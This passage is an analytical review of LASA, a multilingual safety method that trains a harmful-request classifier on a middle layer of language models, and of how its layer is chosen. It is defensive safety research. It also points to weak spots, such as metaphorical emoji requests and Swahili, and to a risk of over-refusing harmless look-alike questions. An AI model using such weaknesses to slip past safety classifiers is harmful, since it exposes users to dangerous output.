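| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 25 | 62.5% | 20 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 42 | 65.6% | 32 |

All seven layers lie in the middle region, but the region is wide. In a 64-layer model, the range from 43.8 to 67.9 per cent covers about 15 layers.

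The t-SNE plots show the same progression. Prompts group by language in the early layers, by question in the middle and by language again near the output. Another set of plots is more relevant to the classifier, because it shows harmful and harmless prompts in English and Swahili. In the middle layers, the harmful prompts from both languages lie together, and so do the harmless ones. In the early and late layers, the languages are far apart, but each still has a visible boundary between harmful and harmless prompts. If the two boundaries run in the same direction, a classifier trained on English could work in Swahili despite the distance. The plots can't show whether they do, because t-SNE does not preserve directions.

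### Most of the advantage is in Swahili

Yang and colleagues tested the models on two collections of harmful requests, MultiJail and a translated version of HarmBench, and GPT-4o judged whether each reply was harmful. LASA reduced the average rate of harmful replies across both collections and all ten languages from 24.7 to 2.8 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 18.8 to 4.1 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. The rate after LASA was also around 4 per cent in the larger Qwen models.

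Ordinary training achieves most of the reduction in Llama. KTO, a method that learns from replies labelled desirable or undesirable, reached 4.4 per cent without a classifier, so LASA itself accounts for 1.6 percentage points of the reduction. In Qwen, the best ordinary method was ORPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies and reached about 7 per cent.

The published results for each language show that Swahili accounts for most of LASA's advantage. Averaged over the other nine languages, LASA's rate in Llama was 1.8 per cent, compared with 2.4 for KTO. In Qwen it was 2.4 per cent, slightly worse than the 2.1 for ORPO. In Swahili, LASA reduced Qwen's rate on MultiJail to 13 per cent, while the ordinary methods left it between 44 and 57 per cent. On HarmBench, the rate was 25 per cent with LASA and 56 to 79 per cent with the ordinary methods.

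Yang and colleagues also combined the classifier with two other training methods. These are the Swahili rates, averaged over both collections:

| Training method | Llama, alone | Llama, with classifier | Qwen, alone | Qwen, with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 41.5% | 19.0% | 59.0% | 15.5% |
| KTO | 22.0% | 12.0% | 65.0% | 19.0% |
| ORPO | 25.5% | 18.5% | 50.5% | 28.5% |

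The classifier helped in all six comparisons, which is good evidence that it transfers to Swahili. But the rate also depended heavily on the training method, ranging from 15.5 to 28.5 per cent with the classifier at the same layer of Qwen. A difference of a few points between two layers would be small by comparison.

The judge, GPT-4o, was also least reliable in Swahili. When Yang and colleagues checked 200 of Llama's answers by hand, they found that GPT-4o was right 96.5 per cent of the time overall but only 80 per cent in Swahili. Some of the Swahili replies they present as successes are garbled rather than clear refusals. Random mistakes by the judge would shrink a real difference between methods rather than create one, so LASA's large gain in Swahili is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

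### Five layers of one model

The main evidence for the choice of layer is an ablation on Llama-3.1-8B. Yang and colleagues repeated the training with the classifier at two layers near the input and two near the output. The chosen layer did best, and results got worse toward both ends. With the classifier at the final layer, the rate of harmful replies was 8.0 per cent, higher than the 4.4 per cent for KTO without a classifier.

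LASA's training method could make a poor classifier worse than none. If the warning text precedes refusals during training, the model may learn to refuse only when it sees the warning. It would then be more likely to answer a harmful Swahili request that the classifier misses. If this explanation is right, the ablation mainly measures how well a classifier at each layer transfers between languages.

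The ablation supports choosing a middle layer over one near either end. It does not show that layer 14 is better than layer 12 or 17, because Yang and colleagues didn't test neighbouring layers. They also didn't test a fixed rule such as "use the halfway layer". Llama is a poor model for comparing that rule with the silhouette score, since its halfway layer is only two layers from the chosen one, whereas the two are ten layers apart in Qwen3-32B.

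Neighbouring layers could also be hard to rank with one training run each. When Yang and colleagues changed only the translation tool, LASA's rate on MultiJail varied between 1.4 and 1.9 per cent, and two adjacent layers might easily differ by less than that 0.5-point range.

Testing five layers can also miss a second peak. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) tested a multilingual steering method at every layer of Gemma-3-12B on a reasoning task. Layer 6 gave the largest average gain, 13.9 percentage points, and the final layer, 47, gave 13.4. The task and intervention were different from LASA's, so this result is no reason to expect two peaks for LASA, but it shows that the best layers for a multilingual intervention are not always in the middle.

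### What the robustness checks leave open

The silhouette curves kept their shape and peaked in about the same place whether the translations came from GPT-4o, Google Translate or the open model NLLB, so the bottleneck is unlikely to be a result of one translator's style. Tests on larger models show that the whole system works at several sizes, but Yang and colleagues ran them only at the chosen layers, so these tests provide no further evidence for the selection rule.

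None of the checks varied the number or kind of questions used to choose the layer, although adding a single near-paraphrase can change the choice. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that very homogeneous data could make the bottleneck harder to identify.

They also studied how the classifier's accuracy in Swahili depends on the model's general ability in Swahili, measured by MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. For the Qwen2.5 models, the relation closely followed

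classifier accuracy = c · [1 − a · exp(−b · MMLU accuracy)]

with R² = 0.988. This formula has three adjustable constants, and the experiments used only six sizes of Qwen2.5, so the close fit is not very surprising. The general pattern is plausible, since a classifier can't recognise harm in a request the model doesn't understand. But the same pattern could appear at many layers, and the analysis covers only the chosen ones.

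A more serious gap is that Yang and colleagues studied only clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests, leaving out harmless requests that look harmful. LASA did not lower average scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and conversation, so the classifier can't be flagging everything. But those tests contain few questions that resemble harmful requests.

*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) suggests that the choice of harmless examples could matter a lot. The study trained a probe to detect harmful requests in English and tested it in nine other languages. When the harmless examples were ordinary instructions, the probe's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, stayed above 0.98 even in Swahili and Amharic. When the harmless examples resembled harmful requests, AUROC fell sharply in the same languages. LASA's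 classifier may have a similar weakness, especially if its harmful and harmless training examples came from different collections. It might then refuse many legitimate Swahili questions, and the rate of harmful replies would not reveal the problem.

Yang and colleagues report one clear weakness of LASA, on requests written partly in emoji. When the symbols closely matched the words they replaced, LASA reduced harmful replies from 29 to 3 per cent. When the model had to infer the meaning from a loose or metaphorical sequence, the rate fell only from 33 to 11 per cent. They attribute this to a general limit of semantic alignment, which works less well when the harmful meaning is only implicit. But ORPO without the classifier reached 4 per cent on the same prompts, so the fine-tuned model could recognise many of them. LASA may do worse because the meaning becomes clear only after layer 14, in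 which case a classifier at a later layer would do better on these prompts.

### Related systems

No independent group appears to have repeated LASA's layer comparison. The closest relative is an earlier system by Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, which also trains a classifier of harmful requests at a layer chosen for similarity between languages. Their score is essentially the excess similarity of translations that Wu and colleagues measured. In Llama-3.3-70B, it peaked at layer 57 of 81. Classifiers at four layers had the following average accuracy on four collections of toxic text:

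| Layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 64.4% |
| 57 (chosen) | 73.4% |
| 75 | 68.3% |
| Last | 59.1% |

This result, from a larger model and a different score, independently supports avoiding both ends of the network. But the nearest other layer tested is 18 layers from the chosen one, so this comparison, like LASA's, doesn't show whether nearby layers would work as well.

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) tests a geometric rule more directly, for steering a model to write in a chosen language. At each layer, it builds one steering vector per language and correlates the vectors with one another. With λ for the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, it computes

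shared structure = largest λ / Σλ
separability = 1 − shared structure

and selects layers where the two are equal. In Llama-3.1-8B this happened at layers 13 to 15, around LASA's layer 14. Steering there gave the best balance between producing the right language and keeping the text good, and did better than steering at earlier or later layers. When the prompt already asked for the same language as the steering vector, however, text quality in Llama kept improving toward the last layers. Even for one model and one kind of vector, the best layer depended on the task.

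t-SNE plots have been less useful for choosing a layer. In *GUARD-SLM*, Mia, Molto and colleagues (2026) found that different kinds of prompt formed distinct groups at every layer, so they chose a layer by classifier accuracy instead.

Safety information also appears to lie in more than one region. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, examined every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the two models in LASA's main tests, as well as Gemma-2-9B. Languages shared the most safety-related features in the middle layers, but the features that best predicted whether a reply would be harmful were mostly in late layers. In Llama and Qwen, those late layers were also where safety and language features were most entangled. This fits the poor result for LASA's classifier at the final layer. The late peak is compatible with choosing a middle layer, because Upadhyaya and Sikdar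 labelled each prompt by the model's reply, whereas LASA's classifier has to recognise a harmful request before the model replies.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* instead attributes the language gap to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts in languages with little training data. If that is right, a researcher should choose the layer with the best separation between harmful and harmless Swahili prompts, which the query silhouette does not measure.

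The exact layer may not matter much, at least for detecting harm in familiar data. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) trained safety classifiers at several layers of four models. Average accuracy differed by only about 3 percentage points between layers of the same model, compared with about 8 between models. *SALLIE* (2026) averages detector scores over a band of layers instead of choosing one. Either approach would be a useful comparison for LASA.

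### The missing full sweep

To settle whether the silhouette rule works, researchers would have to repeat LASA's training with the classifier at every layer, then compare results at the rule's chosen layer with those at the best layer and at the layers chosen by simpler rules. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B would be better test models than Llama because the silhouette and halfway rules disagree more on those models.

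A full sweep of Qwen2.5-7B would take 28 fine-tuning runs, or 84 with three random seeds per layer. LASA's design allows a much cheaper first pass, because the classifier affects the reply only by adding or omitting the warning. Researchers could fine-tune the model once, using the true labels to decide when to insert the warning. They would then generate two replies to each of N harmful test prompts, one with the warning and one without, and judge both. Let y be 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a safe one, and let c(i, l) be 1 if the classifier at layer l flags prompt i and 0 if it doesn't. The rate of harmful replies at any layer is then

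rate(l) = (1/N) Σ [c(i, l) · y(i, warned) + (1 − c(i, l)) · y(i, unwarned)]

With 2,000 prompts, this takes 4,000 replies for the whole network. Each layer still needs its own classifier, but these are small, and one pass over the training prompts provides the hidden states for all of them. The shortcut differs from LASA, whose model learns from the classifier's actual predictions, including the wrong ones. Complete LASA training runs at five or six layers would show whether the shortcut ranks those layers in the same order.

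The classifiers also need comparable thresholds. A classifier that flagged every request would catch every harmful prompt but be useless in practice. Researchers could set each threshold so that the classifier flags 5 per cent of harmless look-alikes in the training languages, then measure how many it flags in Swahili.

The comparison should include at least these ways of choosing a layer:

- the largest gap between the query and language silhouettes
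- the halfway layer
- the relative depth that worked best on average in the other models
- the highest d′ between harmful and harmless prompts

For d′, the direction should come from English, Chinese and Korean prompts, and the separation should be measured on translations of different prompts into other languages. English data alone may not distinguish the layers, because in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), linear probes separated safe from unsafe English prompts almost perfectly across the layers tested. *DataShield* (2026) already uses a score closely related to d′ to choose a layer for filtering training data. The score is the share of variation along the steering direction that lies between the groups, which for two groups of equal size is d′²/(d′² + 4). On the same hidden states, it would rank the layers identically to d′.

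Researchers could report each rule's reduction in harmful replies as a share of the best possible reduction, as Hundia and colleagues did with gains from steering. They should use half of the test prompts to find the best layer and the other half to measure the rates of harmful replies, so that chance doesn't inflate the best reduction. The Swahili test would also need more prompts than LASA's tests used. With about 200 replies and a rate of 12 per cent, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points, and 1,000 replies would reduce it to about 1.

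If layers 12 to 20 all scored within a point of the best layer, the silhouette rule would pick a good layer, but so would the halfway rule, which needs no translated prompts. The silhouette rule would be worth using only if its layer did clearly better than the alternatives in models where they disagree, such as Qwen3-32B, where it picks layer 42 and the halfway rule picks layer 32.
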